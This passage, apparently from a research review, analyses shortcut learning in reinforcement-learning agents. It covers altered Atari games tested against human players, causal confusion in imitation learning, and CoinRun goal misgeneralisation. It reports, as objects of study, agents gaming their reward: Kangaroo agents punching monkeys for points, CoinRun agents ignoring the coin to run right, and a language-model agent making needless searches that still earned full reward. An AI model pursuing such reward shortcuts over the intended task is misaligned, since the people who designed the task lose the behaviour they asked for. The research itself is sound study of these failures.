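Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA copes better because it corrects for outdated experience, collects data from many games at once, and updates more smoothly, but they did not test this by removing one feature at a time. The network could also be responsible. In the main text, they describe IMPALA as the only agent with a more complex network than the small one from the DQN work, but in the appendix they describe the PPO agents as using an IMPALA-style image encoder too. If the appendix is right, the encoder alone doesn't prevent the failure, because PPO collapsed.

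IMPALA was also tested on a separate machine from the other agents because it needed a different software package to run the games. Nothing in particular suggests that this caused the result, but repeating the test with all six agents on one set-up would be an easy way to check.

Like IMPALA, PPO agents were an exception when Blüml and colleagues gave them masks of the objects, with the background removed, instead of the ordinary picture. Agents whose masks kept the objects' appearance scored 18 in ordinary Pong and 12 on LazyEnemy, while agents with plain binary masks scored 19 and 12. Performance fell by about 16% and 18%, respectively, compared with 85% for PPO on ordinary pixels.

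This comparison is more informative than the one with IMPALA, because the learning algorithm was the same. The masks still include the opponent, whose height matched the ball's just as closely during training. The results may differ because the masks make the ball easier for the network to extract, so training gives it more weight, as in the earlier toy calculation about availability. The mask agents also trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million, but shorter training is unlikely to have protected them, since the PPO agents in *HackAtari* trained for even less time and still collapsed.

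These results don't prove that IMPALA or the mask agents ignore the opponent. The agents may use the opponent's paddle when its position is consistent with the ball's and rely on the ball when it isn't, or they may give the ball just enough weight to hit most shots.

### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would set the two heights independently and record where the agent moves its paddle. A researcher could stop the game as the ball approaches, write a chosen height for the ball and another for the opponent into memory, and let the agent play until the ball arrives. Repeating this over a grid of heights would give enough data to fit

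y = β₁b + β₂e + c,

where y is the final height of the agent's paddle, b is now the height at which the ball arrives, and c is a constant. The explanations predict different results:

- If the agent substitutes the opponent for the ball, β₁ is near 0 and β₂ is near 1.
- If it aims for a weighted mixture, both are clearly above 0 and they add up to about 1.
- If unfamiliar combinations disrupt the network, the formula fits well when b and e are close and badly when they are far apart.
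- If the agent follows the ball but depends on familiar rallies, β₁ is near 1 and β₂ is near 0, even though the agent loses full games of LazyEnemy.

Most of these agents receive four frames at once, so the researcher would have to edit several steps in a row to give the ball a consistent path. Sticky actions add noise to the paddle's position, so each pair of heights needs several trials. The ball's direction should also vary, because an agent that predicts bounces will move to where the ball is going rather than where it is now.

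A simpler version needs only recordings of LazyEnemy games. It checks whether the agent's paddle is closer to the ball's height or to the frozen opponent's when the ball reaches the agent's side. Looking only at the first ball of each point would also reduce the influence of unfamiliar rallies, because the agent and the opponent have not yet exchanged any shots.

The two-ball test in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recorded where the paddle went instead of relying on the score, but it only examined which ball the agent chose.

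HackAtari also has four versions of Pong that would make a useful control, in which the ball drifts up, down, left or right. The ball's flight is unfamiliar in these versions, but the opponent's paddle still follows the ball and so remains a good cue. Blüml and colleagues used only LazyEnemy for Pong in their main comparison. If the agents whose scores collapsed there kept winning with a drifting ball, the separation of the ball from the opponent would explain the collapse much better than unfamiliar play in general. If their scores collapsed with the drifting ball too, the LazyEnemy results would be weaker evidence for a shortcut than they now appear.

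## Testing agents on altered games across Atari, with humans for comparison

In the Pong tests, researchers suspected that agents relied on the opponent's paddle and altered the game to check. Most other Atari games have no such suspected cue, so researchers have instead altered many games in many ways and recorded which changes make agents fail. This shows how common such failures are, but each failure needs its own explanation, and a misleading cue is only one possible explanation.

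### Early tests on Breakout and Amidar

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C agents on ordinary Breakout and tested them on altered versions without further training. They compared these agents with their own system, which learns rules for how objects move and uses those rules to plan. With the paddle a few pixels higher than usual, the A3C agents averaged 0.6 points and the researchers' system averaged 41.4. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the averages were 9.6 and 35.2. With a group of bricks that jumped to a new place after every hit, they were 6.8 and 21.4.

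Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had not learned how its actions control the paddle and how the paddle controls the ball. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they did not report A3C's score on ordinary Breakout, so nobody can calculate any drop in score on the altered versions. The agents had also trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what is usual today, so they may have played poorly even before the game was altered.

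A later study of Amidar did include the original score. In this maze game, the player earns points for walking along each segment of a grid for the first time and must avoid five enemies. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an editable copy of the game, Intervenidar, and trained an improved version of DQN on it. They then filled in one segment before play began, as if the player had already walked there. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of the original.

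Witty and colleagues argue that the strictest test uses states no player can reach in the ordinary game, because the agent cannot have practised them. One example is an Amidar board that starts with one segment filled in. A state that a different style of play would reach is a less strict test, since the agent may have passed through it while exploring.

The agent did worst when the researchers filled in one to four segments or started the player somewhere else. It mostly stood still and often died without completing any segments. The altered boards were still playable, since separate agents trained on them earned 77% and 90% of the original agent's reward. An agent trained with one to four enemies missing earned only 14%, even though playing against fewer enemies sounds easier.

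The collapse most likely happened because the agents had memorised a route. The game was deterministic, the player always started in the same place, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable, so one good sequence of moves would work every time. Agents that made 50 random moves at the start of each training game, and so could not rely on one sequence, scored almost twice as much on the altered boards.

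According to *Toybox* (2019), which presents the rebuilt games that Atrey and colleagues used for their saliency tests, moving an Amidar enemy by hand has no effect if the enemy follows a timetable, because it jumps to its next scheduled position at the next step. Researchers can learn something by moving an enemy only if it chooses its moves based on where it is.

### Why easier games are more telling

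A lower score on a harder game is weak evidence that an agent learned the wrong policy, because even a player who understood Ms. Pac-Man perfectly would score less if the ghosts moved twice as fast. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on task simplifications, which are changes that should leave human players scoring at least as well as before. As with the frozen opponent in Pong, they take failure on an easier game as a sign that the agent learned the wrong policy. However, an agent can learn a wrong policy without relying on a misleading cue. Researchers also need to show for each game that people find the altered version no harder, which is the purpose of the human study described below.

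### Six algorithms on 17 games

Blüml and colleagues tested the six kinds of pixel-based agent from the Pong comparison on 17 games, each with one to four variations, for a total of 32 variations. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. Training and scoring followed the same procedure as in Pong, with sticky actions on.

The table gives the PPO scores for the variations that people also played, leaving out Pong. The human scores are averages over participants.

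| Game | Change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player drawn as a paint roller | 1,052 | 271 | 115 | 360 |
| Asterix | Obelix replaces Asterix | 8,588 | 5,594 | 1,358 | 20,384 |
| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 1,062 | 0 | 269 | 242 |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins | 67 | 80 | 110 | 192 |
| Boxing | Player coloured red | 99 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
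| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 18 | 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 301 | 9 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 997 | 674 |
| River Raid | Firing only when necessary | 16,186 | 933 | 2,407 | 13,223 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 1,836 | 0 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
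| Space Invaders | Shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 238 | 287 |
| StarGunner | No mountains | 29,288 | 15,781 | 2,436 | 2,937 |

PPO outscored people in 11 of these 14 games in their original form. In the altered versions, people outscored PPO in 11, with Boxing roughly level. The other algorithms mostly did no better than PPO. None of the six algorithms averaged more than 81 points in Kangaroo without monkeys. All five algorithms tested on the altered Bank Heist scored zero; no C51 agent was available for that game.

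Raw scores can hide a failure or exaggerate a success. In Bowling, PPO's score rises from 67 to 80 when only the top two pins are in use, but random play averages 90 in that version. In Asterix, random play rises from 219 to 2,063 points when Obelix replaces Asterix, which suggests that the altered game awards more points. Performance change partly corrects for such shifts in random scores.

Several agents coped with the changes, and some scored much higher. PPO scored 413 in Breakout when all the bricks were red, slightly more than its usual 391. In the space shooter StarGunner, when the flying enemies stayed still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. The agents had never seen motionless enemies in training, so unfamiliarity alone does not make every agent fail.

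IMPALA was the most robust agent overall, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Its average over the variations still stayed above the human reference. This is possible because human-normalised scores have no upper limit, so a few very strong games can outweigh many collapses, even though the averaging method discards the top and bottom quarters of the results. A score of zero in Kangaroo counts as roughly 0%, whereas IMPALA's 10,415 points in Space Invaders, with the shields moved by one pixel, count as about 675%. The count of 10 games out of 15 is therefore more useful than the average for judging robustness.

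### The same changes with human players

Participants in the online human study each played one game, following the same schedule as for Pong: practice, a test on the original, then a test on the altered version. They received £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 that depended on their scores. The researchers analyzed data from 128 of the 160 people who finished, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Elsewhere the paper gives the number analyzed as 134. Both figures work out to eight or nine people per game.

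People improved in 13 of the 15 games, and Blüml and colleagues describe 11 of the gains as drastic. The evidence is stronger for some gains than for others. In six games (Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest), the 95% confidence intervals for the original and altered versions do not overlap. In Boxing, people averaged −3 in the original and −1 in the altered version, while random play averages slightly above zero in both. By the formula for performance change, that is a gain of about 53%, but on average people still lost to the computer, by slightly less.

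Human scores fell in two cases, by about 5% in Bank Heist and about 37% in Ms. Pac-Man. PPO's score fell by 98% on the same Ms. Pac-Man variation, which changed the maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the human players were tired, since most of their scores had begun to fall before the maze changed. They also suggest that players may have learned a safe path through the first maze that was useless in the second. If so, people made the same kind of mistake as the agents, to a smaller degree. The researchers still count all 15 variations as simplifications, although the new maze does not meet their definition.

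Three features of the design favoured the human players. As in Pong, they always played the altered game last, when they were most practised. They could keep learning as they played it, whereas the agents' weights stayed fixed. They may also have known what to expect, since the instructions for Freeway stated that all the cars would be stopped. Using only each person's first altered game, played without a warning, would more closely match the conditions the agents faced.

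These advantages are too small to explain results such as Kangaroo, where people averaged 2,431 points and PPO averaged zero. The study shows that most of the altered games remain easy for a beginner to play. It is weaker evidence that people and agents faced the same test and differed only in how well they understood the game.

### Colours the network never processed

PPO's score in Breakout fell from 391 to 4, one of the largest drops in the study, but this is weak evidence that the agent relied on a misleading cue. Pixel-based agents receive greyscale images, so a change in colour becomes a change in brightness. The original brightness never varied in training, so it cannot have served as a cue, as with the navy-blue background in Pong. Most likely, the network could no longer pick out the two objects it needed.

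The same explanation fits Boxing, where PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 after the researchers recoloured the boxer it controls. In River Raid, a game about flying a jet along a river, a new colour scheme reduced PPO's score to 368, below the 1,476 that random play earns. An agent that does worse than random is probably repeating some harmful action, such as steering into the bank.

Agents can be sensitive to one object's appearance and indifferent to another's. In Amidar, PPO's score dropped from 1,052 to 271 when its own character looked like a paint roller, but rose to 1,313 when all the enemies looked like pigs. i-DQN was far more sensitive to the enemies' appearance, with its score falling from 666 to 529 in the first test and to 70 in the second.

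A result from one colour change is weak evidence about other colours. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that DQN lost almost all of its score when the bricks in Breakout changed colour. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, DQN scored 144 with all-red bricks and 123 with ordinary ones. The two studies used different agents and shades. Testing a range of shades would show whether the score falls further as the bricks' brightness moves away from the one used in training, as it should if the network is merely failing on unfamiliar input.

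### Points that are no longer there

Some variations remove the thing the agent was scoring from. Suppose that a share s of an agent's points above random play comes from hitting enemies, and the researcher deletes the enemies. If the agent plays exactly as well as before in every other respect, its performance change is

[(1 − s)(M − R) − (M − R)] / (M − R) = −s,

where M is its original score and R that of random play. An agent that earned everything from enemies would drop by 100% even with flawless perception.

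Kangaroo and Seaquest are the clearest cases. Kangaroo agents can hack the reward by punching monkeys, and removing the monkeys cut PPO's score from 13,525 to 0. In Seaquest, a submarine earns points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers. With the enemies removed, it can score only by rescuing divers, and PPO's score dropped from 1,836 to 0.

People scored 2,431 points in the altered Kangaroo and 12,192 in the altered Seaquest, so there were still plenty of points to win. The agents had evidently not learned to win them by climbing to the joey or saving divers. This failing is serious, and arguably worse than misreading a cue, but it comes from what the agents learned to do for reward, not from what they use to find their way. Recording how high the kangaroo climbs, or how many divers the submarine picks up, would be more informative than the score.

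### When the trained action stops being right

A change of rules can make a sound policy wrong. In one version of River Raid, shooting a fuel depot loses the player 80 points instead of earning points as in the original, and PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 7,972. An agent that recognises every depot and shoots it, as it was trained to, would lose points this way. In a James Bond variation, the player's shots go straight up instead of diagonally. PPO's score fell from 2,216 to 481, though its aim may have been perfectly good for diagonal shots.

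Freeway shows how much can depend on the details of a change. A chicken has to cross a road with ten lanes of traffic, moving only forwards or backwards. The researchers stopped the cars in three different ways:

| Agent | Original | All cars stopped | Cars stopped at the edge | One random car stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 | 22 |
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 | 21 |
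| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 | 22 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| MDQN | 34 | 0 | 40 | 24 |

With every car stopped, IMPALA crossed 35 times and PPO 8. With the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, IMPALA crossed 11 times and PPO 39. Reporting only one of these variations would have made one of the agents look robust. The low scores may occur because an agent has learned to wait while a car is close, which is sensible in moving traffic but leaves it waiting forever beside a stopped car.

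When a single random car was stopped, by contrast, all six agents fell to between 16 and 24 crossings. The game itself probably became harder, since such different agents dropped to similar scores. A car that stops in the chicken's path may block it, and then following the intended rule would not help either. People did not play this version, so there is no human score to test this explanation against.

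### Routes and layouts learned by heart

Ms. Pac-Man agents always began in the same maze. In the three other layouts tested, PPO scored 357, 326 and 347 points, compared with 7,225 in the original and about 200 for random play. A network can still tie its moves to places on the screen even though sticky actions prevent it from relying on one fixed sequence of moves. For example, it can learn to turn left at a certain corner because turning left there has always worked.

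Whether this is a shortcut depends on the intended rule. If the agent is meant to play mazes of any shape, then it is a shortcut, because a corner's position on the screen is a cue that holds only in the training layout. But the agent has learned the intended task if the goal is to play this one maze well. Geirhos and colleagues' point that people decide which rule is intended is especially relevant here, because nothing in the training signal favoured the more general task.

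Frostbite may involve something similar. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, and an ordinary landing on fresh ice is worth 10 points on the first level. When the floes were lined up and motionless, PPO averaged 9 points, about one successful landing per game. The agent may have learned to time its jumps for drifting floes. But the variation changes both the position and the movement of the floes, so the score does not show which change caused the failure.

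### Variations that isolate a cue

A variation can single out a misleading cue only if every object looks as it did in training, the same actions earn the same points in the same situations, and the suspected cue no longer matches the right action. Only a few of the 32 variations come close to meeting all three conditions, and LazyEnemy, the version of Pong with a frozen opponent, comes closest.

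The shifted shields in Space Invaders are a promising second case. The player shoots from behind three shields, and moving them a few pixels hardly affects which shots they stop. PPO and IMPALA handled the change fairly well, but DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 points when the shields moved by one pixel and to 475 when they moved by three. The usual preprocessing shrinks the screen to 84 pixels across, which reduces a three-pixel shift to only about one and a half pixels.

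DQN may have been using the shields as landmarks for placing its cannon. Its network could also be fragile, since even a shift this small changes the brightness along every edge. If DQN was using the shields as landmarks, moving them three pixels to the right should move the positions from which it shoots by about the same amount. Nobody appears to have checked this, and without that check the lower score does not establish a shortcut.

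In one variation of Boxing, the two boxers swap positions. The agent's boxer always began on the same side in training, so a network could use the side of the screen to tell the boxers apart or to decide which way to punch. PPO's score fell from 99 to 57 and C51's from 77 to −16, while IMPALA's stayed at 94. Because the colours and the aim of the game are unchanged, this test gives better evidence of a shortcut than recolouring a boxer does. A network might still fail because it never had to punch in the opposite direction during training, which would be a missing skill rather than reliance on a wrong cue.

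StarGunner provides a negative result. Its mountains scroll as the player moves, so they carry information about the player's movement, much like the scenery in the work of Song and colleagues. One variation freezes the mountains, which should badly hurt any agent that steers by them. IMPALA, MDQN and i-DQN lost less than 5% of their raw scores, and C51 gained slightly. DQN lost about a fifth. PPO lost a third, although its results varied so much that the confidence intervals overlap. Removing the mountains cut i-DQN's score from 55,411 to 9,726, so i-DQN seems to need something to be there but not to depend on how it moves.

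Of the 15 variations that people also played, only the frozen opponent in Pong and the shifted shields in Space Invaders come close to testing whether agents rely on a misleading cue. Most of the others show that agents are brittle, or that they learned to collect points in unintended ways. The evidence that agents fail on easier games is therefore much stronger than the evidence that shortcuts cause those failures.

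### Rewriting the games as editable code

HackAtari can alter only what the console keeps in memory, which limits how finely a researcher can separate these causes. In Kangaroo, for example, it can delete the monkeys but cannot move the ladders, because the memory does not contain the ladders' positions. *JAXtari* avoids this limit by reimplementing about 45 games from scratch in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors, so a researcher can change any rule, picture or reward in the code.

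The new games imitate the originals closely but not exactly. To check them, the developers had one language model extract each game's rules from the official documentation and original manuals, and a second model compare those rules with the code. People then played the old and new versions side by side. In Frostbite, the second model flagged that reversing the direction of the ice no longer costs a block once the igloo is complete, a rule the manuals do not mention. The human testers confirmed that the original game works this way too.

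Learned policies do not transfer between the two versions, because small differences in timing are enough to disrupt them. The developers therefore trained new PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games, for 10 million steps with three random seeds, and tested them on altered versions without further training. Most alterations lowered performance, though some occasionally raised it, and the absolute change was well above zero overall. Results varied by game, and on several games the pixel-based agents failed even when the alteration simplified the task or changed only the graphics.

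This repeats the main finding of Blüml and colleagues in independently written games, so a quirk of the old emulator is unlikely to be the cause. But the overall figure is not a measure of shortcut learning, because some of the available alterations make a game harder, such as faster opponents in Tennis, and others change what earns points. *JAXtari* warns that not every alteration is a meaningful test, and recommends reporting changes to appearance, movement, reward and difficulty separately. The agents also trained without sticky actions, with only up to 30 idle moves at the start of each game, so they had more opportunity to rely on memorised timing than agents in the 2025 tests.

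According to *JAXtari*, agents find the same behavioural shortcuts in the new games as in the old ones, for instance in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. If so, these habits come from the design of the games and their rewards, since the code is different. There is little evidence for the claim so far. The paper makes it in a single sentence, and Bank Heist is not among the 15 games used for the tests.

The editable code is probably more valuable for the experiments it makes possible. Researchers can now stop the ice in Frostbite and line it up as separate changes, which would show which one defeats the agent. In Kangaroo, a mirrored set of ladders would test whether an agent can climb towards the joey or has only learned one route. In Pong, a new variation moves the opponent at random, so its height is useless as a guide to the ball throughout the game, not just while the ball approaches the agent.

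Such tests also take little compute. Training a pixel-based PPO agent for 100 million steps takes about half an hour on one graphics processor, so a researcher can readily train a second agent on each altered game, as Witty and colleagues did for Amidar. The second agent's score shows how well a network of the same kind can play the altered game, so it is a fairer standard than the score on the original game.

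## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

When an agent fails in an altered Atari game, researchers often don't know which cue it relied on, or whether it relied on a misleading one at all. They can avoid this problem by planting the cue themselves. They add a feature to the training game that predicts the right action or the reward, decide how reliably it does so, and then break the link in the test. If agents trained without the cue do well and otherwise identical agents trained with it do badly, the cue is very likely the reason. The progress bar that Hüyük and colleagues added to Pong was a planted cue of this kind. (Other researchers have planted hint pixels to test human judges, as the next section describes.)

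### The previous action, drawn on the screen

The best-known experiment of this type is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Its agents learned by imitation, not by reinforcement. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, an expert plays the game while the researchers record each observation o and the action a that the expert took. A network then learns to predict the actions by minimising

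L = −(1/N) Σ log π(a_i | o_i),

where N is the number of recorded pairs and π(a_i | o_i) is the probability the network gives to the expert's action. The network receives no reward and does not play during training.

The experts were PPO agents playing Pong and two driving games, Enduro and UpNDown. One group of imitators received the ordinary images, two consecutive frames at a time. For the other group, the researchers drew a small number in the lower left corner showing which action the expert had taken one step earlier. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. When the imitators played for themselves, the number stayed on the screen but showed the imitator's own previous action.

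Imitators trained without the number approached the expert's scores as the researchers supplied more demonstrations, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. The paper shows the scores only in graphs, averaged over five runs. In Pong, the imitators trained with the number predicted the expert's actions more accurately in demonstrations they had not trained on, but scored lower when they played.

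### Why a more informative screen made a worse player

An expert often holds the same action for several steps. Suppose it changes its action once every ten steps. A network that just copies the number on the screen then predicts 90% of the expert's actions without using the ball or the paddles. It is wrong only when the expert changes its action, such as when it starts moving towards the ball. If this network plays Pong and begins by staying still, it keeps copying that action and loses 21 to 0 without moving. Real imitators do better because they also learn something about the ball, but the number still biases them towards repeating their previous action.

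The number predicts the expert's next action without causing it. Both depend on what happened one step earlier: the previous action determines the number, and the previous action and screen together determine where the objects are now, which is what the expert responds to. The difference can be written with the "do" notation from causal inference, in which do(number = up) means that somebody sets the number to "up" by hand:

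P(next action | number = up) ≠ P(next action),

P(next action | do(number = up)) = P(next action).

Behavioural cloning learns the first relation, which holds only while the expert is playing. De Haan and colleagues compare this to a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the road and dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, and so never start braking.

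Testing on more recordings of the same expert can't reveal the mistake, because the number predicts the expert's actions just as well in those recordings. The researchers also tried to find the true causes statistically in MountainCar, a simple task. The two real causes of the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it, and the planted variable carried 0.654. Once they accounted for the previous state and action, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, so the method would have rejected the real causes too.

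To solve this, the researchers compressed each Pong image into 30 values and trained one network to work with any subset of them hidden. They had the network play games with different subsets hidden and used the total rewards to estimate which values to keep. The resulting policy matched imitators trained on compressed images without the digit. The researchers then changed the discarded values and redrew the image to see what those values represented. The digit changed while the ball and paddles stayed where they were, which is good evidence that the digit had caused the problem.

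### Why this is not the Pong shortcut

A reinforcement-learning agent would probably not learn to rely on this cue. It plays during training, so the number always shows its own last action, and copying that action earns no reward. In support of this, De Haan and colleagues tested GAIL, an imitation method in which the learner acts in the environment during training, on a simulated hopping robot and found no significant difference between its training curves with and without the extra information.

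The opponent's paddle in Pong is a more persistent cue than the previous action. It follows the ball no matter who is playing, so practice doesn't break the correlation the way it does for the previous action. The imitation experiment shows that a network can rely on an easy cue instead of the real one, but it gives little evidence about which cues a network would still use after reinforcement learning.

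Some researchers dispute the causal explanation even for imitation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, mentions earlier work that attributes the problem to feedback-driven covariate shift instead. On this view, the imitator's small errors take it into situations the expert never recorded, where it makes more errors. But the imitators without the number also had to deal with their own errors, and they played well with enough demonstrations. Covariate shift alone therefore can't explain the gap between the groups, although the number probably makes the shift worse.

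An imitator can often infer the previous action from past frames, even without a number on the screen that shows it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving study in which imitators that received the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than those that didn't. But when they drove, they covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the others, and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

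### The same symbol in more Atari games

In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on 27 Atari games. Their experts were DQN agents late in training, and their imitators received one frame at a time. They also proposed a remedy, OREO, which makes it harder for a network to rely on any single object. A separate network assigns each region of an image one of 512 codes, and similar-looking objects tend to share a code. While the imitator trains, OREO randomly hides all the regions with a given code half the time. The number is therefore often missing, so the imitator also has to learn from the rest of the screen.

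| Game | Plain cloning, no symbol | Plain cloning, symbol | OREO, no symbol | OREO, symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.7 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Enduro | 226 | 241 | 514 | 523 |
| UpNDown | 3,782 | 4,221 | 4,187 | 4,578 |
| Mean of 27 games (human-normalised) | 82.0% | 73.2% | 114.9% | 105.6% |

The symbol did much less harm here than in the original experiment. It lowered the scores of plain cloning in 18 of the 27 games but raised them in eight, including Enduro and UpNDown, two of the three games that de Haan and colleagues used. In Pong, the difference of half a point is smaller than the variation between runs. A difference in the experts may explain why the symbol did less harm, since it is a weaker cue when the expert changes its action more often.

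OREO raised the mean by about 32 points with the symbol and about 33 without it, so most of its benefit can't come from protecting the imitator against the planted cue. Park and colleagues argue that the ordinary games already contain similar cues, such as the score display in Pong. Their argument is supported in Pong, where imitators trained with the score visible played poorly when the researchers masked it, while those trained with it masked played adequately either way. But OREO may also just reduce ordinary overfitting, since each imitator learned from only 20 or 50 recorded games. A simpler method that hides random patches of the network's internal feature map, without regard to objects, also raised the mean by 17 to 19 points.

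### Using human gaze to find the relevant objects

A newer approach uses information about where people look. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes in total. Pong was not among the games. For each frame they built a mask that is brightest where the player was looking, with weaker spots for where the player looked just before and after. They then trained imitators with

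loss = L + λ · (mean squared difference between activation map and gaze mask),

where L is the cloning loss above, the activation map shows which regions of the image produce strong activity in the network's last convolutional layer, and λ was 10. The penalty pushes the network to respond to what the player looked at. The imitator needs no gaze data when it plays.

In these experiments, the previous-action symbol lowered the score of plain cloning in all 15 games, by between 1% (Freeway) and 64% (Demon Attack). It did more damage than in the 27-game study, possibly because the experts were human. People may hold an action for longer than a DQN agent does, which would make the symbol a better cue.

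On average, the gaze penalty improved on plain cloning by 27.1% with the symbol and 13.0% without it. OREO improved on plain cloning by 11.3% with the symbol and 13.0% without it. The gaze penalty therefore seems to counteract the planted cue in particular, but it did not fully restore performance. In Qbert, plain cloning scored 8,646 without the symbol and 3,597 with it, and the gaze penalty raised the second score to 5,840. In 11 of the 15 games, gaze-trained imitators with the symbol still scored below plain imitators without it.

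A number in the corner is an easy case for this method because players have no reason to look at it. The opponent's paddle in Pong would be harder, since a player may well watch it to aim.

### A coin that was always at the end

The CoinRun experiment used reinforcement learning, so it is closer to the Atari agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of this platform game. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end.

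The share of coins collected is a misleading measure of this behaviour. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent that collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. But a policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping right collected it in 55.50%. The agent evidently collected most of the coins only because they were in its path. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, confirmed this by making the coin invisible, which barely changed their agent's reward.

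Being further right is a misleading cue because it predicted the reward perfectly in training and then stopped doing so. The agents' behaviour is also goal misgeneralisation, because they could still jump over obstacles and dodge enemies but used these skills to reach the wrong place. An agent whose skills had failed would have died or got stuck, and Langosco and colleagues counted those outcomes separately.

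The coin had always been both at the far right and next to a wall, so they also tested which of these cues the agents had learned. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the network that predicts reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. So the actor, the part that chooses actions, had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to expect reward at the wall, and neither depended much on the coin.

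The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin in the test, and higher shares reduced it further. This is a surprisingly small dose. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of the altered levels, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, ignoring it costs only

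0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.8%

of the available reward. Training was long enough, at 200 million steps, for that small difference to matter.

Varying the coin's position slightly in every level can also work. Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agents learned to find coins throughout the level. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a cue until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

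### Language-model agents that search for no reason

*Spurious Tool Use* describes another controlled experiment, in which researchers planted cues for a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and rewarded it for correct final answers. They attached a cue to the factual questions, such as an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. The cue did not affect whether a search was needed, but in training it appeared only with questions where searching helped.

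To measure the shortcut, the researchers gave the trained model maths problems with and without a cue and compared how often it searched. The answer-tag cue raised the search rate on the harder maths set from 1.7% to 23.4%. Another cue, which imitated a label from a web index, raised the rate on easier problems from 0.9% to 40.1%.

They then weakened the correlation for the answer-tag cue by attaching it to some of the maths problems in training. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate in the test.

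| Share of cued training questions that went with search | Harder maths | Easier maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect largely vanishes between 80% and 70%. The researchers call this a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because they trained only one model at each level and tested only one cue this way. The drop is much larger than the fluctuations in the last three rows.

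A strong correlation was not enough to create a shortcut. When the researchers attached cues that suggested programming to the maths problems, the model did not learn to run unnecessary code on factual questions. Its maths accuracy also barely improved, staying around 45% to 50%, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The researchers conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. The cue's wording also mattered, since programming cues attached to the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

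Changing the reward removed the shortcut. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. The effect of the cue fell to 0.3 points or less, with little or no loss of accuracy. This works because the penalty applies directly to the unnecessary call. Without the penalty, a model can search needlessly, ignore the result and still receive the full reward.

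### How strong the correlation has to be

In both experiments, the shortcut weakened as exceptions became more common, but at very different rates. In CoinRun, exceptions in just 2% of levels made a large difference. In the tool experiment, with an exception rate of 20%, about half of the shortcut's effect remained on harder problems and most of it remained on easier ones.

The amount of reward lost on each exception probably explains much of this. An agent that misses the coin loses all the reward for that level, whereas a needless search often loses none. If a needless search spoiled one answer in 50, to take an invented figure, then always searching when the cue appeared would lose only 0.4% of the reward on cued questions, even if 20% of those questions were exceptions. The tool-using model also trained for just 30 updates, so it had less opportunity to learn from small differences in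 reward. The way training examples are selected matters too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that adversarial selection of levels prevented the failure at shares of exceptions where random selection did not.

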